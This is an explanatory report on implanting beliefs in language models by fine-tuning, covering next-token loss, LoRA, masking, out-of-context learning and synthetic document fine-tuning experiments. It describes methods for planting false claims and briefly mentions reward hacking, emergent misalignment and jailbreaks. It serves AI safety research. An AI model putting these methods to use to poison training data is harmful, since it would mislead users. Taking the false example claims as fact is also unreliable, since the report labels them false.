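# Belief implantation in language models through fine-tuning on argumentative text

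## What it means for training text to change what a model believes

Belief implantation means training a language model on chosen text so that it answers and acts as though some claim were true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained a model on documents in which cakes bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. When they later asked the model for a rough estimate about bakeries, it used 450°F.

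Researchers change models' beliefs on purpose. *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin et al., 2025) lists several uses in AI safety: giving a test model chosen beliefs about its own situation, replacing dangerous knowledge with harmless errors, and setting traps that would expose a model with bad aims. Training could also change beliefs unintentionally. Ordinary web text is full of opinion columns, advertising and debate transcripts, in which people argue for things at least as often as they report them. It is not obvious whether a model picks up a claim from an argument as readily as from a plain statement, and the way training works allows for either.

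### Next-token training

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a run of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Training compares these probabilities with the token that did come next in some existing text. The measure of error, which engineers call the loss, is a sum over the whole text:

L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability the model gave it, given the tokens before it. Suppose a training text contains the false sentence "The capital of Australia is Sydney", and the model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.02. With natural logarithms, that token adds about 3.9 to the loss. Training then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) slightly to lower the total loss. Once the probability of "Sydney" has risen to 0.9, the token adds only about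 0.1. Training pushes up the observed token's score in proportion to 1 − p, so it changes the model much more where the text was surprising than where it was already predictable.

The sum has no term for truth or for the author's sincerity or purpose. If a geographer and a paid propagandist write the same string of tokens, the two texts have the same loss and change the weights in the same way.

Language models can learn to be sensitive to a text's sincerity or purpose. Satire, encyclopedia entries and legal pleadings continue differently, so telling them apart improves a model's predictions and lowers its loss. But the model can learn this sensitivity only from patterns in the words, and low loss on the training text does not guarantee that it will carry over to answering questions. Suppose a thousand documents all say "Sydney" below a line reading "The following is a work of fiction". A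 model can fit them by raising the probability of "Sydney" everywhere, or only below such a line. Both solutions fit those documents equally well, and the difference shows only when somebody later asks about Australia without that line.

The factor 1 − p is one reason the words around a claim could matter. If a speech opens with "Tonight I shall argue that the capital is Sydney", the model can easily predict the claim when it recurs three paragraphs later, because the claim has already appeared in the text. There p is close to 1, so the repeated claim barely changes the weights. This argument rests on the formula alone, with no experiment behind it. It is also weakened by the fact that the model must predict the claim in the opening sentence too, where no earlier copy raises p.

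### Fine-tuning, adapters and masking

Developers first train a model on a very large, general body of text (pretraining), then train it further as a chat assistant. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen body of text. The fine-tuning methods relevant here use the same training formula as before and change only the text.

Adjusting every weight in a model that has 70 billion of them is expensive, so experimenters mostly use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It leaves each original weight matrix W frozen and learns a correction to it:

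W′ = W + (α/r) · BA

If W has d rows and d columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d columns. The rank, r, limits how complicated the correction can be, and α sets its strength. For d = 8,192 and r = 64, the correction has about 1 million trainable numbers, against 67 million in W. Wang and colleagues used this rank, with α = 128, for most of their work on openly available models. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reports in *practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* that rank 32 worked well.

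The evidence suggests that even such a small correction can hold more than a shallow change, at least for single claims. Slocum and colleagues trained a rank-1 adapter that did much worse than a rank-64 one after one pass through 40,000 documents, but implanted the belief strongly after ten passes. When Wang and colleagues tried to implant blatantly false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, adjusting all the weights worked better than LoRA. Results obtained with LoRA may therefore understate what full training on the same text would do, though that comparison covers one model and a handful of claims.

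The chosen text comes in two formats. Document training uses plain prose, such as a news story or a textbook page, and computes the loss on every token, as in pretraining. Chat training uses exchanges between a user and an assistant, and by convention computes the loss only on the assistant's tokens. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, which describes work on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, uses "midtraining" for document training and "SFT" (supervised fine-tuning) for chat training.

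Leaving tokens out of the loss is known as masking. In the formula it amounts to a switch:

L = −Σₜ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where mₜ is 1 for a token that counts and 0 for a masked one

A model still uses masked tokens to predict the tokens that follow, but training doesn't push it to produce them. An experimenter can therefore mask a claim's framing, the words that tell a reader how to take it. A masked disclaimer or role instruction affects later predictions but adds nothing to the loss. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), each training example opens with a masked block that states a false fact, followed by a document that a language model wrote on the assumption that the fact is true. The loss covers only the document, so the model isn't trained to predict the surprising block, and presumably learns mostly how to follow one.

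Masking part of a training text, so that it doesn't count toward the loss, can change how much a model learns from the text. Slocum and colleagues generated chats in which the assistant repeated a false claim. When they masked the user's turns, as is usual, the trained models went along with the claim less than models trained on documents did. When they included both sides of the conversation in the loss, this difference disappeared. The users' questions may also convey the claim, since people ask about what they take for granted, or models may simply learn more when more text counts toward the loss. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

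The same group also put a short fixed tag at the start of every document and masked it, and they mixed ordinary web pages into the training text. Without these two steps, their models kept bringing up the implanted claim in answers to unrelated questions. The steps made such mentions much rarer but left belief about as strong when a question did concern the claim. *practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* reports that Apollo dropped the tag because its researchers wanted the claim to surface during tests without a direct question. How often a model mentions a claim is therefore partly separate from whether it accepts the claim. A framing might work as the tag does, by tying a claim to certain contexts without making the model doubt it.

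The two formats can overlap. OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted only chats with a scored assistant reply, so Wang and colleagues had the user say "DOCTAG" and the assistant answer with an entire document. This implanted the claims more strongly but did more damage to the models' general abilities. Training on plain documents can also cause problems when the model is already a chat assistant. In Apollo's experiments, some models became less reliable at ending their replies and continued into random tokens or web-like prose. This happened in 2% to 10% of cases for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and almost never for Kimi K2.5.

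### Belief as behaviour

Wang and colleagues define belief in a fact, loosely by their own account, as "behaving consistently with that fact in a wide range of contexts". Belief in this sense is a disposition to answer and act, whether or not the model has inner experience. An implanted belief is one that a model lacked before training on chosen text and has afterwards. It can be true, but experimenters usually pick false claims because they could not tell whether a model learned a familiar truth from the fine-tuning or already knew it from pretraining. Wang and colleagues also used some true news from after the end of the model's training data, which it could not have learned in pretraining.

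The "wide range of contexts" requirement is the hardest part of the definition to meet. Slocum and colleagues took a model with no special training and told it in the prompt to pretend that a false account of the world was true. The model scored as if it believed the account on direct and multiple-choice questions, but its scores dropped when they also told it to scrutinise its own reasoning. Questions about the claim are therefore a poor test of belief by themselves, because a model that is only pretending can pass.

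The main reservation about the definition is that a model may have no single, crisp belief to measure, but rather a collection of belief-like tendencies that show in different kinds of task. Wang and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model used that law to solve a physics problem, but picked out the true account when shown it alongside the false one. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) go further in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, arguing that questions about what a current model believes are difficult to answer at best and at worst may have no determinate answer. Kinds of training text can still be compared, because this only requires measuring which kind shifts the model's answers more on the same questions. The questions do need to be varied, because otherwise a text that shifts one tendency will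 be mistaken for one that shifts them all.

### Four ways to put the same claim

Take the claim that scrapping bus fares cuts car traffic. It could enter a training text in any of these forms:

- Assertion: "Car traffic falls when a city scraps its bus fares."
- Argument in the author's own voice: "Critics doubt it, but I think scrapping bus fares would cut car traffic, because many short drives happen only to save the price of a ticket."
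- Argument attributed to someone else: "The transport union argues that scrapping bus fares would cut car traffic, because many short drives happen only to save the price of a ticket."
- Assigned-side advocacy: "The draw has put me on the proposing side, so I will argue that scrapping bus fares cuts car traffic, because many short drives happen only to save the price of a ticket."

Argumentative text, in this report, is text that offers reasons for a claim its author leaves open to dispute. A textbook that explains why traffic falls also gives reasons, but it is assertion, because its author treats the claim as settled. The two are easy to confuse in practice. Slocum and colleagues generated their documents from background descriptions that included corroborating reasoning for the false claim, so even their "assertions" came with a good deal of support.

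A human reader discounts these sentences to different degrees. The union may have an interest in the matter. The debater would have said the opposite if the draw had gone the other way, so her saying it is no evidence, and only her reasons can count. A model in training can make such a discount only if the text contains grounds for it. Suppose somebody instructs one model to write a speech for the proposing side and then trains another on the speech alone. If the speech is word for word what a sincere advocate would have written, the second model gets the same training it would have gotten from sincere argument. The assignment can make a difference only if the instruction stays in the training text, whether or not it is masked from the loss, or if writing on assignment leaves some trace in the style.

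When the training text keeps the attribution or the assignment, a model can lower the loss in more than one way. It can fit "the transport union argues that scrapping bus fares would cut car traffic" by learning only about the union, or it may strengthen its association between free buses and emptier roads regardless of who is speaking. Reasons given for the claim connect it to other things the model has already learned, about ticket prices and short drives, and those connections might help the model retain the claim better than it would a bare statement.

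The question is whether fine-tuning on arguments for a claim implants it any less than fine-tuning on text that asserts it, when the claim, the amount of text and the test questions are the same. The arguments could be in the author's own voice, attributed to someone else, or written to defend an assigned side. No experiment appears to have compared assertion with argument while holding everything else fixed, so the answer has to be pieced together from experiments that come close.

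## How a claim met only in training reaches later answers

A claim can reach a model's answer through the prompt or through training. If the prompt contains the sentence "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German", the model computes its reply from input that includes those words, and its weights do not change. Researchers call this in-context learning. If the sentence appeared only in the fine-tuning text, it is absent when a user asks a question, so it can affect the answer only through the weights that fine-tuning changed. Using information learned this way is called out-of-context learning, and every implanted belief depends on it. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in an early version of *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*.

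A training step on a text changes the weights by −η∇L_text, where η is a small step size and ∇L_text is the gradient, the direction in which the text's loss rises fastest. To a first approximation, the loss on some later answer then changes by

ΔL_answer ≈ −η ∇L_text · ∇L_answer

Training on a description of Pangolin makes a German reply more likely only to the extent that the gradient for the description points the same way as the gradient for the reply. The two texts may share no words, and a model can learn to predict the description perfectly while still answering "What's the weather like today?" in English.

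### Fictitious chatbots and paraphrase

Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023) tested this case in *Taken out of context*. They invented seven chatbots, each with its own task. For example, Pangolin replies in German, Aardvark gives a country's international calling code, and Albatross answers incorrectly. They fine-tuned OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on descriptions of the chatbots, with no examples of any of them doing its task. Each test prompt named a chatbot and asked it a question without mentioning its task, and the model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Before fine-tuning, GPT-3 did the right task 2% of the time.

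In the first attempt, the training set held 300 identical copies of each chatbot's description. After up to five passes through it, the model scored at most 6%, which the researchers attributed to noise in the scoring. They then had ChatGPT reword each description 300 times, in lines such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", and accuracy rose to 17%. They also added three more chatbots whose descriptions came with worked examples, to teach the model that descriptions predict behaviour, but these examples had no effect without paraphrasing. Paraphrasing as little as a tenth of the training set was enough for the model to outscore the untrained one.

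Berglund and colleagues leave open why paraphrases matter so much, but they found one clue. After fine-tuning on "Johann Xavier Smith was the mayor of Icardsville in 2014", a model became no more likely to supply his name after "The mayor of Icardsville in 2014 was called". It had learned the link only from the name to the office, and paraphrases will often include sentences that put the office first. A new paraphrase is also harder to predict than a repeated sentence, so it changes the weights more.

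If that is right, argument has an advantage over a bare assertion repeated many times. Someone who argues for free buses will usually state the claim at the start, restate it when answering an objection and return to it at the end, in different words each time. This is only an inference, and it gives argument no advantage over a varied set of documents that all assert the claim. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024) gives the inference some support. It reports that fine-tuning on plain statements tends to teach models which words appear together, and that models generalise better from text that implies a fact than from text that states it.

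Reciting a description of a chatbot was much easier than acting on it. Even the smallest models learned to recall the chatbots' tasks almost perfectly when questions were worded in new ways, but larger models were better at acting on the descriptions. A test of recall alone would have suggested that all the models held the same belief.

The descriptions could also influence a model without showing in its ordinary replies. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's small model LLaMA-7B on the chatbot descriptions, then trained it by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever outputs earn a reward. The prompt asked for a film review as Pangolin would write it, with no hint of German. A positive review earned up to 1 point, and any reply in German earned 10. Within 500 steps, the model replied in German 88% of the time. A second model, fine-tuned on the same text minus the Pangolin descriptions,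 never earned the larger reward. A score of 17% on a direct test can therefore understate how much a model has taken from its training text.

These figures come from models that are long out of date. Later fine-tuning implants claims far more firmly, as the 450°F bakery estimate in Slocum and colleagues' work illustrates. Later studies have also found a wider range of effects carrying over from training. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) reports that Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to make risky choices and found that the models then described themselves as risky, though no training example had described them that way. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes another of Betley's experiments, in which training a model to give nineteenth-century bird names made it answer questions in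 general as if it were living in the nineteenth century.

### Learning which sources to use

So far, the training texts have all agreed about what Pangolin does. In a separate experiment, Berglund and colleagues gave two conflicting descriptions of each of 60 chatbots, one attributed to an invented outlet called TechNews and the other to BusinessNews. For 40 of the chatbots, the training set also included descriptions with no outlet attached, which matched one of the two conflicting ones. The model could use these to work out which outlet was usually right. The researchers then asked it about the other 20 chatbots, for which it had seen only the conflicting descriptions.

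When the unattributed descriptions always agreed with TechNews, GPT-3 gave the TechNews version for 98% of the test chatbots. It did so for 100% when TechNews was right nine times in ten, and still for 92% when TechNews was right only three times in four. When the outlets were equally reliable, it gave the TechNews version for 60%. The experiment tested only recall, and early attempts to make models act on the more reliable source's descriptions were inconclusive.

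Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested whether a source's track record changes how much a model absorbs from that source's later statements. They call the effect implicit meta-learning because the model learns how to learn without being designed to. Their main experiment used Pythia, an openly available model with 2.8 billion parameters, and data about 4,000 famous people whose names they replaced with random strings.

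In the first stage, the training text mixed definitions with questions and answers. A definition consisted of a tag, an alias and a name, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "qwerty" is the tag. The two tags were random strings that meant nothing to the model beforehand. Definitions with the reliable tag agreed with the answers elsewhere in the text. For example, if xyz was defined as Cleopatra, the answer to "What did xyz do?" was "Queen". Definitions with the unreliable tag disagreed with the answers, so an alias might be defined as Socrates while the answers described someone who lived in Britain. Each definition and each question was in a separate document.

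The second stage introduced new aliases for new people, with definitions under both tags but no questions or answers, so nothing in it showed which tag marked correct definitions. The researchers then asked questions about the new aliases and counted an answer as correct if it fitted the person in the definition. Since the two kinds of definition differed only in the tag, any difference in accuracy between them had to come from what the model had learned in the first stage.

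The model was better at answering questions about aliases that carried the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the differences "small but significant" across 20 runs with new tags and aliases. The gap widened when they asked directly for the person's name. Among Pythia models, the effect first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters. The researchers also found it, weakly, in a tiny text model trained from scratch, and in an image classifier.

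Within each stage, the model's losses on the two kinds of definition were nearly identical, so two texts can fit a model equally well and still differ in how much they affect its answers. The gradient formula suggests how. After the first stage, and before any training on the new definitions, the researchers compared the gradient of each new definition with the gradients of the questions about the same alias. These gradients were more closely aligned when the definition carried the reliable tag, so a training step on that definition would improve the matching answers more. The discount also seems to happen during learning, because a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activations while it processed a question could not identify which tag the alias had carried. The model was therefore probably not retrieving the tag at that point and using it to determine whether to apply the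 definition. Why the gradients align in this way remains unexplained.

Three results limit how far this can protect a model from bad text. First, the model had every reason to ignore the unreliable definitions in the first stage, but it answered slightly worse about those aliases than about aliases with no definition. It had therefore absorbed some of the false content, perhaps because the words stood side by side. When the researchers put the definitions into the prompt instead, the model learned to ignore the unreliable ones. A warning that makes a model ignore a claim in the prompt may therefore only weaken the effect of the same claim in training.

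The second result is that, oddly, when the researchers gave some of the new definitions a third tag that the model had never seen, it named those people better than the ones whose definitions had the reliable tag. The researchers have no explanation, and the order reversed when they merged the two stages into one. When the reliable tag was right for 95% of aliases rather than all of them, the model drew more on false definitions with that tag than on true ones with the unreliable tag.

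A phrase such as "I have been assigned this side" can mark text as unreliable only if the model has learned that text under it is a poor guide to other text. Pretraining may or may not teach that. More recent evidence on real sources is discouraging. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026), models read claims from named sources in the prompt. How far they moved towards a claim had a correlation of only 0.09 with the source's actual reliability and 0.46 with their own ratings of the sources. The models therefore did apply their ratings, but they rated the sources badly. That experiment involved no fine-tuning, but naming credible sources in synthetic training documents has also made little difference.

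### Conclusions that no training text states

An argument offers premises as well as a conclusion, so it matters whether the premises alone could implant the conclusion. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) left the conclusion out of the training data. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to predict the distance and direction between known cities and "City 50337", which was Paris. No document gave its name, and they excluded every known city within 2,000 kilometres so that a nearby one couldn't reveal the answer. They did the same with four other hidden cities, using about 5,000 examples for each.

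When asked afterwards which city the code stood for, the models named the right one 56% of the time on average. They could also use this knowledge to choose between the city's typical food and foods from neighbouring countries, putting 57% of their probability on the right one. When the researchers instead put up to 200 of the same documents into the prompt and did not allow written reasoning, the models essentially failed. The researchers take this as a sign that the model had worked out the location during fine-tuning, not while answering.

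In another task, the models learned the bias of a coin from single flips. Telling a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. Treutlein and colleagues could tell which coin a model had trained on from the probability it gave to a bias of 0.8 for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models. The models did poorly on harder tasks, such as working out which two unnamed functions had produced a set of numbers, but still did better than the baseline.

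Scattered evidence can therefore implant a claim that no document states, but the premises of an argument may not, for two reasons. First, thousands of distances fix the hidden city's location almost completely, whereas the premises of a political or moral argument seldom settle the matter. Second, representing City 50337 as Paris helped the model predict every training example, so training rewarded that inference thousands of times. Accepting the conclusion of an essay on bus fares would do little to help a model predict the essay's premises, which the text already states.

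Reasoning forward from stated premises is the harder direction. Berglund and colleagues trained models on separate documents saying that Pangolin answers in German and that a company called Latent makes Pangolin, then asked how Latent's assistant would reply. The best model did the right task 9% of the time, though GPT-3 managed the German task on most inputs with one particular prompt. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) similarly summarizes later work as showing that deductions from training text become more accurate as models grow, but that models still struggle to chain several statements together. A model would need that kind of chaining to reach a conclusion that an argument leaves unstated. Most arguments state their conclusion, so for ordinary argumentative text the question is what the reasons add to a claim the text already makes.

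The reasons a text gives for a claim may help implant it even when they are bad reasons. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue from experiments on five language models that correct and false inferences from new facts come from a single mechanism, which associates concepts whether or not they are causally related. If so, a model in training has no separate step for checking whether a premise supports the conclusion. An irrelevant reason could then strengthen a claim as much as a good one, if it ties the claim to enough other concepts. This last point is speculation, because Huang and colleagues did not test arguments.

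### When the training texts disagree

A debate contains the case against a claim as well as the case for it. Suppose a fraction q of the training texts complete "When buses are free, car traffic…" with "falls" and the rest with "rises", and nothing else in the texts separates the two groups. If the model gives "falls" a probability p, its average loss on that word is

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

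which is lowest at p = q. The best-fitting model simply reproduces the proportions in its training text. If 60% of the texts say "falls" and the model always outputs its most likely word, every answer will be "falls".

Real training might depart from this if true statements were easier to learn than false ones. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models of 3.5 million to about 3 billion parameters from scratch on mathematical problems. In the main experiments each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A common way to score such a model is to check whether it prefers the correct answer to one particular wrong answer. That comparison is biased: if errors can take ten forms, a model that merely copies the training frequencies gives the truth 0.5 and each error 0.05, and the truth wins without any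 real preference for it. Krestnikov instead compared the correct answer with every wrong answer that the error generator could have produced:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σᵢ P(falseᵢ))

On this measure, a model that only copied the frequencies in its training data would score exactly 50%. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters assigned 59% of the probability to the correct answers. When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule, the correct share was between 43.5% and 48.8% at every size in the main series, slightly below half because the false answers were slightly shorter. Models of up to 3 billion parameters showed no preference either. With consistent errors, the models' preference depended on how often each answer appeared in training. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the model favored the false answer in 72% of comparisons,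 and at 80% it did so in 90%. The correct answers were favored over one false rule of a different design, by 55.6% to 44.4%, and Krestnikov has no explanation for this. He also withdrew his earlier claim that models prefer whichever system is simpler to describe, after finding that the one-to-one comparison had produced the effect.

These are small models doing arithmetic, but what they failed to filter out resembles one side of a debate, since a competent case for or against free buses is consistent from speech to speech. These results give no reason to expect next-token training to favor the true side. On this evidence, a model trained on equal amounts of both sides should give a new claim roughly even odds, and one trained on unequal amounts should lean towards the side with more text.

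Frequency is also a good but incomplete predictor of factual recall in large models. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that models are more likely to recall facts that occur more often in the training text, across languages and from early in training. *LMEnt* (2025), however, reports cases in which models forgot very frequent facts and learned rare ones, possibly because of when a fact appeared in training or how the text referred to the people and places involved. Style may also matter. Krestnikov cites 2024 work by Li and colleagues in which models trained on conflicting information followed the more formal texts. An encyclopedia entry might therefore outweigh several opinion columns because of its formal style, rather than because it states a claim that the columns argue for or against.

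It is also unclear what counts as an occurrence of a claim. Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, counted how often pairs of words appeared in the same document in the training text of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. GPT-J completed "Bell Labs is owned by" with Google, which appeared with Bell Labs in 5,167 documents, instead of the correct answer, Nokia, which appeared with it in 1,744. In 38% of GPT-J's wrong answers, the word it gave appeared with the subject more often than the right answer did. When the right answer never appeared with the subject, this rose to 95%. Larger models made fewer mistakes, but their accuracy still rose with how often the subject and the right answer appeared together. The same was true of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a smaller set of questions.

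A count of this kind ignores what a document says about the two words. An article that denies any link between vaccines and autism pairs them just as an article that asserts one does. Kang and Choi measured a correlation and did not train models on opposing texts, so their result surely does not show that models learn only from such pairings. If models did, a rebuttal would strengthen the claim it attacks, and adding the other side of a debate would make matters worse. But a small experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggests that denials are only partly effective. They replaced their random tags with the words "is" and "is not" and ran only the second stage. When asked for the name directly, the model linked an alias to a name more readily after "is" than after "is not", but the "is" statements had no advantage on questions about the person's country and other attributes.

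The effect of a two-sided corpus may depend heavily on whether opponents of a claim offer an alternative answer. Someone who disputes that Toronto is the capital of Canada will name Ottawa, so each side's text trains the model towards a different word, as in the arithmetic experiments. But someone who disputes that free buses cut traffic may mostly repeat the claim with a "not" added. The effects of the two sides should therefore come closer to cancelling out in the Toronto case than in the bus case, although no experiment appears to have compared the two.

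Pretraining text already contains many such disputes. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) estimates what share of the relevant documents support various disputed medical claims. In Dolma, a large open training corpus, 31% of the documents on vaccines and autism support a link, compared with 61% of those on fluoride and cancer. If proportions alone decided the answer, a model trained on Dolma would deny the first link and affirm the second. A corpus of assigned debates would usually be more evenly split. It would also lack other text showing who had been right, which made source learning possible in the experiments with tags and news outlets. The model's answer would then depend on what it had learned in pretraining, which would give it no reason to favor either side of a claim it had never seen before.

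## How synthetic document fine-tuning implants a claim, and how deeply

In synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), an experimenter describes a world in which some claim is true, has a language model write thousands of documents set in that world, and fine-tunes another model on them. The training texts don't conflict with each other because a model writes them all to fit the same description. The documents treat the claim as settled, so SDF shows how deeply assertion can implant a belief. Argumentative text would have to implant beliefs as deeply to be equally effective.

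### From one description to 40,000 documents

Wang and colleagues start from a universe context, a description of a world in which the claim is true. One claim that Slocum and colleagues implanted is that traders unconsciously favour prices in Fibonacci ratios. Its universe context, several paragraphs long, credits the discovery to an invented Dr Elena Marconi, cites an analysis of 14 million trades, explains the effect with brain scans and mentions a hedge fund whose forecasts improved by 23%. Such detail makes a claim more believable and also settles in advance what else would be true if the claim were. If gravity followed an inverse cube law, for example, the documents would have to agree on whether a year was still the same length.

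A language model then turns the context into documents:

1. It extracts a list of key facts from the universe context.
2. For each key fact, it lists types of document in which the fact could naturally appear, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers.
3. It expands each type into several specific ideas. For the cake claim, a news article might become a profile of a bakery that has just replaced its ovens.
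4. It writes several full documents for each idea.
5. It criticises each document and rewrites it to be more realistic and more consistent.

Wang and colleagues at first reported that the rewriting step strengthened belief substantially, but in June 2025 they traced much of this effect to a bug. The model that wrote the first drafts had never received the universe context, so the drafts sometimes contradicted it, and rewriting corrected the contradictions. With the bug fixed, rewriting still helps, but less. Slocum and colleagues found that a second round of rewriting added nothing and sometimes weakened belief slightly.

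Their main runs used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each for every claim:

40,000 × 500 = 20,000,000 tokens

The synthetic documents for one claim, such as that cakes bake at 450°F, total about 15 million words (at three words to four tokens), the length of 150 novels, and all treat the claim as true. Generating them cost about $80 per claim with Claude 3.5 Haiku and $16 with GPT-4.1 Nano. The researchers added 40,000 ordinary web pages from C4, a public collection, and put the masked tag in front of every synthetic document to stop the claim from surfacing everywhere. They then trained a rank-64 LoRA adapter for one pass over the data. When they counted the tag towards the loss instead of masking it, the models accepted the claims less, especially on the harder tests.

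### The claims and the rival methods

Slocum and colleagues chose 24 false claims and sorted them into four classes by how strongly a model's existing knowledge opposes them.

| Class | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | 5 | President Trump dropped his April 2025 tariff plan within days |
| Events before the training data ends | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 |
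| Subtle technical falsehoods | 5 | Roman concrete seals its own cracks by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious falsehoods | 9 | The Berlin Wall was a fabrication by Western intelligence |

The cake claim belongs to the egregious class. Besides the oven temperature, its universe context recommends frozen butter and a quarter cup of vanilla extract, which contradict many recipes in a model's pretraining data.

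The researchers implanted one claim at a time in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and compared SDF with prompting and mechanistic editing. For prompting, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 system prompts (standing instructions that a model reads before a conversation), making each as convincing as it could, and the researchers kept the one that worked best. Mechanistic editing finds a layer of the network that seems to hold a fact and changes the weights there directly, so that the model completes "the optimal temperature for cake baking is" with 450°F. The researchers used an editing algorithm called AlphaEdit, which can only replace one short phrase with another, so they had to break each universe context into single-sentence edits.

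### Using the claim without a question about it

A sceptic could say that a model trained this way only parrots. It has processed the same claim tens of thousands of times, so it repeats the claim when a question resembles the documents. On that view the claim should have little effect on tasks that never mention it. Slocum and colleagues call the opposite property generality, and they tested it in three ways:

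- Downstream tasks, in which the claim affects the right way to do a job. For the cake claim, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven.
- Causal implications, which are questions about a direct consequence of the claim. One asked about heat-related safety rules in commercial bakery kitchens.
- Fermi estimates, or rough calculations of a quantity several steps removed from the claim. One asked for a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last and so on how hot they run.

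Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each answer fitted the false account or the true one, and the researchers discarded ambiguous answers. The SDF models used all but the egregious implanted claims consistently in downstream tasks. The claims also affected the models' estimates and their answers to causal questions. One model trained on the false law of gravity changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Although the models had trained only on English documents, they gave false answers just as often when asked in Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean. Mechanistic editing mostly failed on all three tests.

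When a user asked whether a master's degree in finance should include more psychology, the model trained on the Fibonacci claim recommended adding more and cited Dr Marconi's research as a reason. No training document is likely to have covered that exact decision, so the model must have connected the claim with other information it had learned about finance courses, rather than just repeating its training text.

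But the prompted models also did well on these tests, and one gave almost the same advice about the finance degree because it was following instructions that contained the Fibonacci claim. Generality therefore shows that a model can reason with a claim, but not that it holds to it. The scores for the most recent events are also only partly due to fine-tuning. The researchers had picked newsworthy true events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and the model already found the false versions, in which nothing so dramatic happened, more plausible before it was fine-tuned.

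Another limit is that an implanted belief may shape a model's answers while making little difference to what the model learns in later training. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used SDF to change what a model believed about reward hacking, which is exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. Models that learn to reward hack sometimes start to misbehave in unrelated ways, which is known as emergent misalignment. The implanted belief was meant to reduce this effect, but it did not.

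### Holding to the claim under challenge

Prompting and SDF produced different results when Slocum and colleagues tested how robust the implanted beliefs were. In the simplest test, they used a system prompt to tell the model that it had been "just finetuned on something false" and should answer from common sense and first principles. Belief scores dropped substantially for the prompted models but only slightly for the SDF models.

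In another test, the researchers showed models text that supported the implanted claim and asked what was wrong with it. SDF models typically failed to find the falsehood except in the least plausible claims. One false claim was that a 2022 Kansas amendment had passed, although 59% of voters had rejected it. The prompted model immediately identified the error and gave the real result. The SDF model raised a muddled point about whether courts were still blocking a six-week abortion ban, then repeated that the amendment had passed.

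In the debate test, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the claim over four turns and pointed out contradictions. Prompted models often gave in, and the one in the Kansas debate ended by apologising for "a narrative that doesn't entirely add up". The SDF models mostly kept their position and often tried to convince Claude, using details from the universe context. The model with the Kansas claim attributed the narrow victory to high turnout in rural counties and a campaign message about reasonable restrictions, both taken from the universe context. This hints that reasons in the training text may help a model keep a belief when challenged, though the researchers did not run the same debate with models trained on documents stripped of reasons.

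Pretending also does not explain the results well. The researchers put models in situations where a false answer would cause real harm, which gives a model that is only pretending a reason to stop. For subtle claims and for events before the training cutoff, a model instructed to pretend gave the false answer much less often in these situations than the SDF model did. Wang and colleagues found something similar: models taught false information about hazardous topics almost always repeated it, even when the researchers used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

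Belief in egregious claims was much less secure. In the hardest test, the model sees the full true and false accounts side by side and has to reason about which is more likely. Neither prompting nor SDF scored high on this test when the claims were egregious. Wang and colleagues had earlier found that scores on it fell steadily as claims became less plausible. When Slocum and colleagues also stated an egregious claim in the system prompt of a model already trained with SDF, belief in those claims fell significantly, perhaps because repeating them drew attention to how odd they were.

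Evidence reduced the models' belief in the implanted claim more than argument did. Belief dropped substantially when a simulated web search returned the true account. The untrained model was about equally ready to accept the false account when a search returned it, so the drop seems to reflect both models' general deference to search results rather than a weak implanted belief. An implanted belief may therefore not last long in an agent that browses the web, even if the model defends it firmly in conversation.

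Longer reasoning did not consistently reduce belief in implanted claims when the researchers tested it on Qwen3-32B, a model trained to write out its reasoning before it answers. They implanted six claims and lengthened the model's reasoning in four ways: asking for up to 30 steps, asking for deeper analysis, telling it to think aloud for anything from five seconds to a working day, and forcing it to use an exact number of tokens. In every case, they also told it to question the reliability of its knowledge. In one answer, the model mentioned that 350°F is common advice for cakes, compared it with the implanted 450°F and chose 450°F.

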